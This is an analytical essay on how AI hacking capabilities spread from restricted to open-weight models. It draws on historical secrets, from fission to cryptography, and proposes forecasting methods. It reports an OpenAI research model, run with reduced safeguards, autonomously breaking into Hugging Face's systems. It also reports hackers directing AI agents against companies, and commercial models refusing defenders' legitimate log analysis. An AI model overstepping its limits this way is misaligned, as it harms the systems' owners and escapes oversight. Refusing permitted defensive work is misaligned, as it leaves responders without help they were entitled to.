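Open models may have contributed to some real attacks. A security researcher watched a Chinese-speaking hacker direct AI agents to break into websites belonging to more than 100 companies. The campaign cost about $50 per successful break-in and seemed to combine DeepSeek's models with Anthropic's Claude Code, according to NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*. The report doesn't establish whether the hacker ran a private copy of the DeepSeek model or how much of the work each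 model did. The apparent use of Claude, a closed model, suggests that restricting open models alone wouldn't have prevented the campaign.

Other attackers used ARTEX, an open-source program for security testing that lets AI agents carry out most of a break-in. Microsoft said that a group aligned with the Chinese state had used it against hundreds of organisations, though most of the attempts failed. Microsoft, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack*, described ARTEX as able to use "any AI model", so the use of ARTEX doesn't reveal which model was behind an attack.

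ARTEX's flexibility makes the attackers harder to stop. Microsoft warned that no single provider's safeguards limit the program and no single company can see everything it does, according to Infobae's *Microsoft alertó que hackers de China y Corea del Norte automatizaron ataques* (2026). ARTEX's author withdrew the code in October, but other developers had already copied it.

Some attackers steal access to a substitute for the restricted model. Black Engineer's *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* summarises an Amazon report on an ARTEX campaign in which attackers stole login credentials for AI models and used them to look for more credentials. Such attackers could use a closed model without waiting for an open one, at least until the provider noticed.

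### The defenders whom restriction leaves out

Restricting access can also hinder people responding to an attack. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI later identified one of its own internal research models, which it had been running in a cyber evaluation with reduced safeguards, as mainly responsible. Hugging Face's staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but the first commercial models they tried refused because the records contained real attack code.

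Commey recounts that the staff finished the analysis with a copy of GLM-5.2 on their own machines. This also meant they didn't have to send sensitive evidence to another company. GLM-5.2 was much worse at hacking than Mythos Preview, but it was good enough for this job and available when they needed it.

This account comes only from Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models. The company didn't name the models that refused, and nobody has tested how often such refusals happen or how quickly a provider would lift them. Hugging Face itself recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted model on private machines as a fallback.

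Glasswing also left out many of the people who maintain important software. Besides its credits for running models, Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, but IAPS could not tell how much of the programme's help reached maintainers. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to run as Opus 4.6, so an independent researcher was unlikely to spend thousands of dollars looking for flaws in a project that pays little or nothing for reports. The major manufacturers of industrial control equipment also appeared to be missing from the programme. A cheap model that anyone can download would at least let those left out start looking for flaws.

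Criminals benefit from the same low price and privacy. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that attackers who run such a model privately could manage teams of hacking agents through every stage of a break-in. Attackers also need only one way in, whereas a maintainer has to check each flaw, write a fix and persuade users to install it. Opening a model to everyone therefore helps excluded defenders only if they have the time and money to act on what it finds.

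Some of the benefit doesn't require a public release. Commey suggests that hospitals, power companies and national response teams could keep a vetted model on their own machines, or that providers could offer an emergency mode to responders whose identity they have checked. Either option would have helped in a case like Hugging Face's, but would do little for the thousands of small projects that no provider has vetted.

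## Do ideas kept secret become public as well?

Keeping a model private doesn't stop other people from having the idea behind it. In the best-documented cases, outsiders got hold of secret ideas after a few weeks to about twenty years. Secrets probably last longer than those cases suggest, because nobody can count the ones that never came out.

| Secret | Who held it | How it came out | How long it lasted | Did insiders expect that? |
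|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission releases neutrons (1939) | Physicists in Paris and New York | The Paris group published | Weeks | Most did |
| Carbon suits a reactor, and reactors can make plutonium (1940) | American physicists | The US government's Smyth Report | About five years | Unclear |
| Public-key cryptography | GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency | Academics found it independently | About six years | Unknown |
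| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM and the US National Security Agency (NSA) | Academics found it independently | About 16 years | Unknown |
| How to design a fission bomb | The nuclear powers | Young physicists worked it out from open sources, in a classified experiment | About 20 years, though details remain classified | Many bomb scientists did |
| How to train OpenAI's o1 | OpenAI | DeepSeek published a recipe with similar results | Four months after OpenAI announced o1 | Unknown |

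### Nuclear fission in 1939 and 1940

In January 1939 physicists in New York learned that neutrons could split uranium nuclei. If each split released more neutrons, these might split more nuclei in a chain reaction, which could power an industry or a bomb. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about chain reactions since 1933, and he wanted his colleagues to keep their fission work secret. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!", according to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976).

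Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris, and promised to cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot about fission but didn't mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, so in March Joliot's group published its discovery that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia group had just found the same thing and agreed to hold its papers back.

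On 31 March Szilard's friends cabled Paris with a fuller plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had discovered what, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would share the manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists supported the plan, as did the editor of the main American physics journal and a Washington group working on fission.

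Joliot refused because he believed in open science and feared that losing priority would cost his group the money it needed to develop nuclear power. He also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting. A news agency had mistakenly reported that the Washington group had already announced his result, which made the secret seem lost. On 22 April his group published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. Scientists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments.

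Most insiders expected secrecy to fail. Fermi and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted it would work, and one of Szilard's allies later said they had known it was hopeless. But their pessimism was partly self-fulfilling. George Pegram, who had to decide for Columbia, gave up without knowing how many laboratories had agreed to the plan. The French thought scientists everywhere were racing to do the same experiment, but only Columbia was.

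A year later, secrecy worked. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Fermi and a colleague found that carbon absorbs very few, and Pegram persuaded Fermi not to publish. German scientists measured carbon's absorption incorrectly, abandoned it and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, which they never got enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the correct value might have changed the course of the war. Louis Turner, at Princeton, also withheld a paper predicting that a reactor could make what we now call plutonium.

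By the summer of 1940, the physicist Gregory Breit had persuaded journals to send him fission papers before printing them. His committee censored American fission research without government involvement. The main difference from 1939 was that Germany was defeating France. Ernest Lawrence, who ran a major laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

Even then, two of Lawrence's colleagues at Berkeley published the first step towards plutonium in June because they hadn't seen its connection to fission. Researchers can only keep an agreement to withhold dangerous results if they recognise which of their results are dangerous.

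### Two secrets in cryptography

Until the 1970s, cryptographers assumed that two people who wanted to communicate secretly had to share a secret key beforehand. James Ellis of GCHQ recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that nobody had any incentive to look for an alternative that seemed so clearly impossible. He shared the assumption until he read a wartime report about a telephone system in which the receiver added noise to the line and subtracted it afterwards. He then asked whether written messages could work in a similar way, and proved in a few minutes that they could.

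Ellis wrote up the proof internally in January 1970, but he had no practical method. His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers, P and Q, and gives out their product N. The sender turns a message M into

C = M^N mod N,

where "mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N. An eavesdropper who sees N and C can't recover the message without finding P and Q, which is extremely hard when they are large.

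Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976. In April 1977 three researchers at MIT published RSA, which uses M^e, with e chosen freely. Cocks's method is the special case where e equals N. GCHQ had kept the idea secret for about six years and a practical method for less than three and a half before both became public without a leak.

GCHQ kept quiet about its own discovery for much longer. According to The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars*, Ellis met Diffie in 1982 and told him "you did more with it than we did", but didn't reveal the secret. GCHQ published Ellis's account in December 1997, a few days after his death. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reported that Diffie accepted that GCHQ had made the same discovery.

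Ellis's remark to Diffie seems fair. In *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, Schneier (1998) points out that GCHQ never thought of digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message. He also claims that GCHQ didn't see its discovery as a way to manage keys. That is harder to believe, because Ellis begins his account with the armed forces' trouble managing their keys.

Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for longer. It is a way of attacking ciphers by encrypting pairs of messages and studying how the differences between them change. Many ciphers combine a message with a secret key using an operation written ⊕, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. If a and b are parts of two messages and k is part of the key, then

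(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b.

An attacker can follow likely differences through the cipher without knowing the key, because the key cancels out. Pairs that follow the expected pattern then give clues to the key.

IBM's team knew about this attack by 1974 and designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which became the US standard in 1977, to resist it. Coppersmith (1994), a member of the team, explains in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that they kept their reasoning secret after discussions with the NSA. They had decided that publishing it would reveal the attack, which worked against many other ciphers. Many people wrongly suspected that IBM's silence concealed a deliberate weakness.

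Several outsiders approached the idea at about the same time. One published an attack in 1988 that used part of it, and another published the full method in 1990. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who had been working on it since 1988, soon followed with several papers. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, they say that FEAL, a Japanese cipher, motivated the first version of their attack. IBM had strengthened DES against the attack so well that people studying the cipher may have had little reason to suspect the attack existed. Biham and Shamir learned of IBM's earlier work only shortly before their book went to the publishers.

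Neither Ellis nor Coppersmith mentions how long his colleagues expected the secret to last.

### Designing a bomb from open sources

After the war, many of the scientists who had built the atomic bomb argued that its principles couldn't stay secret. A group in Chicago told policymakers that many nations could make bombs if they had the material, according to CERN Courier. *A tale of openness and secrecy*, in Physics Today, describes nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania who opposed scientific secrecy and set out in the autumn of 1945 to learn how the bomb worked and publish the details.

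In 1964 the American weapons laboratory at Livermore tested a stronger version of the claim by asking physicists with recent PhDs to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. The National Security Archive (2025), which has published the declassified records, calls this the Nth Country Experiment because it was meant to show what some unspecified country could do. Three physicists put in a total of about three man-years of work. They had a rough design by the end of 1965 and a final one a year later. One of them recalled a Livermore physicist telling him that the bomb would have been roughly as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

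Livermore kept the participants away from its weapons designers and let them communicate with the committee supervising them only in writing, because an expert's facial expression might have revealed whether they were on the right track. But unlike the wartime scientists, the participants knew that a bomb was possible and could read twenty years of published research on explosives and nuclear physics.

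The experiment doesn't show that anyone with access to a library could have done the same. The participants ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and had access to Livermore's computers. Nuclear Museum notes that two Livermore reviewers disagreed with some of the calculations, though heavy redactions make it hard to tell how serious the errors were. *Weekly document 8 reexamining the nth country experiment 1967* (2012) also points out that designing a bomb on paper is far easier than building one. Livermore's report estimated that the reactor and processing plants would typically cost $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run.

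The US government still withholds most of the report, including the list of public sources that the physicists used. Every source on the list was unclassified, but someone trying to design a bomb could use the list to learn which publications to read, which is the kind of attention hazard Bostrom described.

### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's recipe

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explained that the company had used reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, to teach the model to work through problems in writing. It also revealed that results kept improving with more training and more time to think. On a hard mathematics exam, o1 averaged 74%, compared with 12% for an earlier model.

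OpenAI didn't describe o1's training algorithm or data. It published a few examples of the model's full reasoning but hid the rest from users, citing "competitive advantage" as one reason. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, complained that customers had to pay for reasoning they weren't allowed to see. Opinions differed on how much OpenAI had revealed. Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1* called the amount of information substantial, while *o1 a technical primer* considered four hypotheses about how the model worked.

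DeepSeek published a working method in January 2025, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, on questions with answers that a computer could check. The model answered each question 16 times, and each answer received a reward r. The training algorithm then compared each answer with the others in its group:

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

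Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0, each correct answer gets an A of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Nobody has to show the model how to reason. R1-Zero's score on the same kind of mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek also gave the learning rate, the number of training steps and many other settings. At least one part of the method, the algorithm, was already public in a 2024 paper. No one outside OpenAI can confirm that the two companies used the same method, but DeepSeek's worked well enough to substitute for OpenAI's. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reports that R1 beat o1 on 5 of 11 benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests.

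David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, offered another explanation when he claimed that DeepSeek had trained its model on the outputs of OpenAI's (Nolan, 2025, *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*). *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?* (AP News, 2025) noted that neither Sacks nor OpenAI had disclosed specific evidence. Training on another model's outputs, called distillation, may have helped DeepSeek, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because OpenAI had hidden most of o1's reasoning and the recipe for R1-Zero rewards correct answers, which doesn't require another model's reasoning.

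OpenAI also kept the method secret for longer than the four months between the two publications, because it must have had the method for some time before announcing o1.

### What shortens a secret's life

A secret is harder to keep when many people are working on the same problem. Sequoia Capital's *Teaching LLMs to Reason Better by Thinking Longer* describes combining language models with reinforcement learning as a "holy grail" for many leading AI laboratories. OpenAI was therefore hiding an answer that well-funded rivals were already looking for. But it does not always take many competitors. In the case of fission, two groups made the discovery almost simultaneously.

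Knowing that a solution exists also helps, because people stop worrying that they are wasting their time. Ellis saw no point in looking for public-key cryptography until he read in an old report that it might be possible. The Livermore physicists already knew that a bomb could work, and after September 2024 researchers knew that reinforcement learning could produce a strong reasoning model. But Diffie and Hellman had no such hint from GCHQ and still arrived at public-key cryptography within about six years of Ellis.

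The third influence is what people gain by publishing. Joliot expected recognition and funding. But Ellis thought a cryptographer's work was most valuable when adversaries knew as little as possible about it, and GCHQ had nothing to sell. Physicists who wanted secrecy suggested ways to make withholding papers less damaging to a scientist's career. Szilard suggested paying young researchers extra if they held back their papers, and Breit proposed eventually publishing the withheld papers with their original dates.

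These cases are too few and too different to show which influence matters most, but they fit the earlier point that secrecy works less well once a product is on sale. A company that uses a new method only internally can hide even the fact that it works, so the four months it took to match o1 are a poor guide to how long such a method would stay secret.

### Secrets that nobody can count

Governments and companies choose which old secrets to reveal. Ellis writes that cryptographers normally get permission to disclose one only when secrecy has no further benefit. By then, somebody else has often published the same idea. Secrets that are still useful stay hidden, so the known cases overstate how often and how quickly secrets come out.

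A simple example shows how large this bias could be. Suppose many secrets all began T years ago, and each comes out at a constant rate after an average of μ years. The ones that have come out so far will have lasted an average of

μ − T / (e^(T/μ) − 1)

years. If T and μ are both 50, about 63% of the secrets will be public by now, and these will have lasted only 21 years on average. A historian who knew only about them would think that secrets came out more than twice as fast as they really do. If some secrets never come out at all, the error is even larger.

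There are some hints of what the public record might be missing. Reason's *Data Privacy* recounts that in 1978, inventors whose work the US government had ordered kept secret took their story to the journal Science. If they hadn't, few people would have heard of the invention. When GCHQ revealed its work on public-key cryptography, Schneier pointed out that nobody outside the NSA knew whether that agency had also discovered it independently.

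Some of the missing cases, however, would raise the number of secrets that failed to last. Before 1997, a historian would have treated public-key cryptography as an ordinary academic discovery, not as a secret that had come out after six years. Agencies may have had other ideas before they were published and never claimed them.

A fairer test is to list all the important discoveries in one field and see which stayed secret. Weart's partial list for the atomic bomb has five discoveries that scientists published and four that they withheld. Rivals still knew some of what was withheld. Groups in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union all worked out that a reactor was possible if they could find a suitable material to slow the neutrons, but only the Americans knew that carbon would work.

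### What AI laboratories leave out of their papers

Most of the evidence on how much AI laboratories withhold comes from comparing individual releases. OpenAI published far less about GPT-4 than about GPT-2, and too little about o1 for another team to repeat the training. DeepSeek disclosed much more about R1, but Mozilla found that even developers who release their weights usually keep the full data recipe secret.

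These examples suggest that the leading American companies publish less about their methods than they used to. But outsiders can't tell what share of a laboratory's discoveries stays secret, because they see only the papers it releases. A laboratory might publish more papers each year while withholding a growing share of its most valuable results. Measuring that share would require access to the laboratory's internal research, or former employees willing and legally able to describe it.

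### Beliefs that nobody can rediscover

The historical cases all involve technical ideas that other people could test for themselves, which is why Cocks and the inventors of RSA independently arrived at almost the same formula. The cases are a weaker guide to AI methods that only a few companies can afford to test, even if the underlying idea is simple. They also provide little evidence about failed experiments, which laboratories have less reason to publish and rivals may have to repeat.

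Private beliefs about when powerful AI will arrive are different again, because a rival can't confirm them by repeating an experiment, and two people with the same information may reasonably disagree. In 1939 Szilard and Fermi both wanted to be cautious about chain reactions, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the danger was real and taking precautions. If a laboratory's staff reveal what they believe, outsiders still have to decide whether the staff are sincere and whether their beliefs are right.

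An idea can also be public without many people thinking about what it means. Badash (1986) found in *Nuclear Fission* that it was common knowledge in 1939 that an enormously destructive bomb had come closer to reality, but few people thought deeply about what it would mean for science, morality or relations between countries.

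## Can the safety community forecast what will spread, and when?

The safety community can forecast only roughly what will spread and when. In April 2026, people inside and outside Anthropic correctly predicted that other developers would soon match some of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber abilities. The dates they gave tended to be too late, and most of their predictions of harm were too vague to check.

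### Anthropic's forecast, by several tests

Anthropic's first numerical forecast seems to have come from Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. He told Axios (2026), in an interview published on 8 April, that other companies would release models with similar abilities in 6 to 18 months. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that "many other AI companies" would have such models in 6 to 12 months, and warned that they could release them without safeguards. Graham's forecast therefore covers October 2026 to October 2027, and the second covers December 2026 to June 2027.

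Whether Anthropic was right depends on what counts as a similar model.

| Test | First met | Time since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| A rival's closed model completes one of AISI's simulated attacks | GPT-5.5, April | Weeks |
| A rival's closed model beats Mythos Preview at writing exploits | GPT-5.6, by July | Under four months |
| An open-weight model roughly matches it on known browser flaws | GLM-5.3, late August | Under five months |
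| An open-weight model matches it across cyber work | Not by October | Over six months |
| Many companies have such a model | No clear evidence by October | Over six months |

On the first three tests, Graham's minimum of six months was too long. It already looked doubtful when he gave it, because the same edition of Axios cited a source who said OpenAI was finalising a similar model. *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, a commentary on Anthropic's documents, mentions that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described similar results. By the summer, GPT-5.6 had outscored Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, according to the security trade publication SC Media. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that a version of GPT-5.6 also beat the newer Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated company network.

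The other two tests are harder to meet. In October Barry still placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier on a broad cyber index. "Many" companies could mean four or fifteen, and Anthropic didn't say which skills a model needs to be "Mythos-class".

The phrase "within 6 to 12 months" is also ambiguous. It could mean at any time in the next 12 months, or it could mean not before six months have passed. An arrival in the first six months would make the forecast right on the first reading but wrong on the second, and defenders who relied on the second would have had less time to prepare than they planned for.

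Anthropic has since judged whether its own expectation came true. In late September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that similarly capable models "have now arrived", based on an analysis of one model, GLM-5.3. Their conclusion is fair for exploit-writing, but Anthropic could choose the test after making the forecast, and forecasters who can do that will usually pass.

A forecast about rivals can also miss a release by the original developer. On 2 June, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic set the safeguards cautiously, so the weaker Opus 4.8 would handle even some legitimate security requests. Paying customers got most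 of a Mythos-level model's abilities, but not the restricted cyber ones, only 63 days after the April announcement.

### What outsiders predicted

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, made one of the better forecasts. In April he said in Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that open-weight models would catch up in finding bugs in "something like six months", which meant early October. GLM-5.3 came out about five weeks before then and scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on CyberGym, according to Z.ai's own figures, though that test doesn't require a model to find flaws unaided.

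Semgrep, a security tools company, found an even earlier sign when it tested models on one common type of flaw, in which a program fails to check whether a user is allowed to see the item they requested. GLM-5.2 scored 39% and the best Claude model scored 37%, on a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms. The test was a single run on one dataset, so the two-point gap means little. GPT-5.5 scored 61% when Semgrep's own software directed it to the relevant parts of a program. Better software around a model can therefore bring a capability within reach without a new model, and a forecaster who watches only model releases will miss the change.

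Semgrep's chief technology officer, Drew Dennison, told SC Media that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at generating exploits. He was right about the models then available, but GLM-5.3 came out later that summer. Another executive told SC Media that frontier abilities reach open-weight models in "a few weeks", much faster than any measured average.

Extrapolating from trends had mixed results. One analyst's trend line, fitted in June, showed the gap between open and closed models closing on 3 December, but on that date the gap was 93 days. Mythos Preview also surprised people who followed the trends closely. In *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forecaster on the discussion site LessWrong admitted having "completely failed to anticipate" its jump. Reading roughly from a graph, the forecaster put Mythos Preview 8 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier,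 and estimated that such a gain had previously taken about six months.

AISI was more careful in July, when it warned that its lag of 4 to 7 months didn't predict whether open models would repeat the April jump. There were two plausible ways to extend the data:

- If open models always follow a closed release after 4 to 7 months, they would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026.
- If they follow the long-run trend instead, they would take longer. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the closed trend, so an open model 4 to 7 months behind that trend would match it after 11 to 14 months, between March and June 2027.

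GLM-5.3's exploit-writing fits the first prediction. Its weaker results on long attacks and on Barry's index mean the second could still hold for cyber work in general. AISI was right to be cautious, because the lag alone wasn't enough to determine which prediction to use.

### Will it spread, and will it do harm?

A capability can spread on schedule without causing the expected damage. Stamos predicted both the spread and its consequences when he said that, once open models caught up, every ransomware gang would be able to find and exploit bugs without leaving traces for the police. The prediction about open models came roughly true. Whether every gang gains that ability also depends on the gangs' skills, and how much damage they do depends on which targets they choose and how quickly people install fixes.

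On 30 October, Lambert reviewed several forecasts of harm, including his own. A few weeks earlier he had written that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected more security incidents, but thought they would look like an acceleration of existing trends rather than a step change in risk. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month and little seemed to have changed.

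Lambert then looked for the warnings he had been arguing against. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, had said on 10 April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile state hackers got the model. Anthropic had written that the fallout from such capabilities spreading "could be severe". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted "chaos". Lambert considered this prediction more reasonable than the other two warnings.

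These warnings are all hard to score. Anthropic used the word "could", which is compatible with any outcome. Wiblin was talking about a leak that, as far as anyone knows, didn't happen. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* predicts chaos if the model is "given to anyone with a credit card", a condition that Lambert's quotation leaves out. Anthropic did start selling a model of that class in June, but with safeguards on its cyber abilities, so in effect that condition wasn't met either.

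Lambert's claim that the world would have been fine has the same problem, because it is also about a leak in April. GLM-5.3 is the closest test, but its weights came out after Glasswing's participants had spent nearly five months finding and fixing flaws. The quiet month that followed might mean that the danger was exaggerated or that the head start worked. It may also have been too short for criminals to put a new model to use. "Black October" doesn't prove Lambert wrong either, because closed models had found the most alarming flaws.

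By the end of October, Lambert largely stood by his view but was "nervous" about it. He conceded that he should have defined "fine", and that some people in the safety community deserved more credit for predicting a period of instability. He now expected the software industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it works. He also argued that how people hear a warning matters more than its exact wording. That may be a good reason to word warnings carefully, but forecasts can only be scored on what the forecaster said.

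*Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes the milder prediction that criminals using open models will do "some number of billions of dollars in damage". This is closer to measurable, but hackers were already stealing large sums, so testing it requires a baseline and a way to tell which losses involved an open model. Lambert mentions a major security incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October, but warns that the industry has been hacked too often to be a good indicator of new harm.

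A scorable forecast of harm might read: "By the end of 2027, a government or court will name an open-weight model as the main tool in an attack that cost at least $1 billion." It would miss smaller attacks and any whose tools nobody identified, but people who disagree about the danger could agree on whether it had come true.

### A method for making better forecasts

The failures above suggest a fairly simple procedure.

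1. Name a task, a threshold and a deadline.
2. List who could reach the threshold, and by what route.
3. Find the past lags for the most similar skill.
4. Adjust for recent signs, such as a rival's scores or a delay in publishing weights.
5. State a probability, and score it when the deadline comes.

For the first step, AISI's simulated company network is a better choice than "Mythos-class". In July, UK AISI and CAISI reported that four publicly released closed models had completed the network, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3 completed it once. The question could be whether, within a year, an independent tester will report that a downloadable model has completed the network in at least six of ten attempts.

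The second step is to list who might spread the capability, and how. Moonshot might improve Kimi, Z.ai might extend its training to longer attacks, and a third developer might distil a closed model. Someone could also steal a closed model's weights and post them. *How scary is Claude Mythos?* attributes Mythos's hacking skills mostly to general improvements in intelligence and coding. Every leading developer is pursuing these improvements, so the list is longer than it would be for a skill that needs rare data.

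Past lags differ by skill, so a forecast depends on which ones it uses. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in cyber than overall, so a general lag may be too long for a hacking skill. But within cyber, AISI found open models further behind on simulated networks than on short tasks. This question is about a simulated network, so the right starting point is nearer to seven months than four.

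Z.ai's announcement of GLM-5.3 is a good example of a sign to adjust for. In the announcement, which CNA reported on 14 August, Z.ai claimed an ExploitBench score of 54.4% and said the weights would follow in about two weeks. Suppose a forecaster had previously given a 30% chance that the public would be able to download a model scoring at least 50% by the end of September. The odds were then 0.3 / 0.7, or 0.43. If such an announcement is ten times as likely when the event is coming as when it isn't, the odds rise tenfold to 4.3, or a probability of 81%.

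The factor of ten is a judgement. It shouldn't be much larger, because nobody had verified the scores and Z.ai might have delayed the weights again. A delay for safety reasons can justify raising the probability that a model is unusually strong and lowering the probability that the public will get it soon.

A common measure for the last step is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 84% scores about 0.03 if the event happens and 0.71 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. It takes many forecasts to tell skill from luck. The forecasts by Graham, Stamos and Anthropic can't be scored this way because none of them gave a probability.

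### Three routes to the same capability

Suppose the forecaster settles on three routes to six completed attempts out of ten, through Moonshot, Z.ai and a developer that distils a closed model. Their yearly rates of success are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. These numbers are made up for the example, and the calculation assumes that the rates are constant, as Commey's did. If the routes are also independent, the chance that at least one succeeds within t years is

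P = 1 − e^(−(0.6 + 0.5 + 0.4)t) = 1 − e^(−1.5t).

This gives a 78% chance of a first success within one year and 99% within three. The most likely route alone has a 45% chance in the first year, so a forecaster who considered only that route would give much too low an estimate. The average wait for the first success is 1/1.5 years, or eight months, at the long end of the measured lags.

The 99% forecast is too high because the routes aren't independent. All three developers might be Chinese, and the Chinese government could forbid them to publish the weights of their strongest models. If there is a 15% chance that a common policy blocks all three routes from the start, the three-year forecast falls to 0.85 × 0.989, or 84%, and the one-year forecast falls to 66%. Neither a longer wait nor more routes subject to the same policy can raise the forecast above 85%.

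SC Media reports that the US did intervene in 2026, temporarily restricting exports of Mythos and Fable until Anthropic added safeguards. Those restrictions covered one company's closed models and didn't bind Z.ai. A policy that blocked every route would have to cover all the developers likely to publish, so 15% may be too high, but it is more sensible than zero.

The forecaster should also learn from a year in which nothing happens. If no route has succeeded by then, the chance that a policy is blocking all of them rises to

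0.15 / (0.15 + 0.85 × e^(−1.5)) ≈ 0.44.

The chance of success in the second year is then about 43%, compared with 66% in the first. Under the simple formula it would have stayed at 78%, no matter how many years passed without a success.

### When will the public have something like GPT-6 Astra?

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Most estimates made that year, including those for specific skills, put open-weight models about four to eight months behind closed ones. This suggests that an open-weight equivalent of Astra will arrive between January and May 2027.

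The range of four to eight months is a weak guide because it mostly reflects differences between researchers' averages, and individual models vary more widely. Raschka's release-day figures ran from 71 to 175 days, and Epoch AI counted 14 months for GPT-4. The chance that an equivalent arrives outside the range may well be more than one in ten.

The lag also depends on how long the developer kept the model before releasing it. In October, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's safety record partly by saying that it had held Mythos back for four months (Constantin, *I take responsibility*, 2026). According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), he said Anthropic had trained a Mythos-level model by February and opened that class of model to the public in June. Counted from February, GLM-5.3 took six to seven months to match Mythos Preview's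 exploit-writing, rather than under five. Rivals can make progress of their own while a model is unreleased, so a forecaster who doesn't know how long OpenAI had Astra can't tell how far they had already come by September.

Open models will match Astra's various skills at different times. One might match its programming in January and still be unable to carry out a long attack in May. Some skills could arrive sooner if unconfirmed reports that Chinese developers distilled Astra are correct. The forecast also depends on at least one capable developer continuing to publish its weights. The dates are best used task by task, as the starting point for the third step of the method.

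### What early access adds, and what confidentiality takes away

People who can test a model before its release know about a jump in capability before it appears in any public trend. Anthropic's staff had known about Mythos since at least February. The public learned of it about two weeks before the April announcement, and only because Anthropic accidentally leaked a draft blog post. Anthropic also briefed US officials, including CAISI, before launching Project Glasswing.

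Testing a restricted model can also help people predict what open models will do later. A security researcher told Axios that he used frontier models to track the development of abilities such as persuasion and finding vulnerabilities. He worried that restricting access would leave defenders with fewer ways to anticipate new capabilities.

But Graham had better access to Mythos Preview than almost anyone, and he still expected its rivals to arrive later than they did. His access gave him little information about what OpenAI and Z.ai were building. AISI and CAISI are better placed because they test models from several companies, but even they may get little warning about Chinese models. They published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot launched it and four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. Stamos told Axios it was quite possible that Chinese developers had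 very good models they hadn't shown anyone.

Testers with early access learn even less about harm. In April, Lambert wrote in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that it was hard to assess the risk without knowing exactly what the model could do or what state the world's digital infrastructure was in. Testers can find out what the model can do, but not the state of the infrastructure, such as how many hospitals have installed last month's updates.

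Confidentiality makes a good forecast less useful to outsiders. A tester who can't publish a model's scores can give a date and a probability but not the main reason for them, so outsiders can't check or correct the reasoning. They may also suspect that the forecast is marketing. Platformer notes that critics often dismiss AI companies' warnings about their own products this way, and its author, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, consulted outside experts for that reason. Mowshowitz openly took Anthropic's word about Mythos Preview, reasoning that a false claim would quickly backfire given the demonstrations and the large companies involved. A lone employee or a small testing group can't offer that kind of reassurance.

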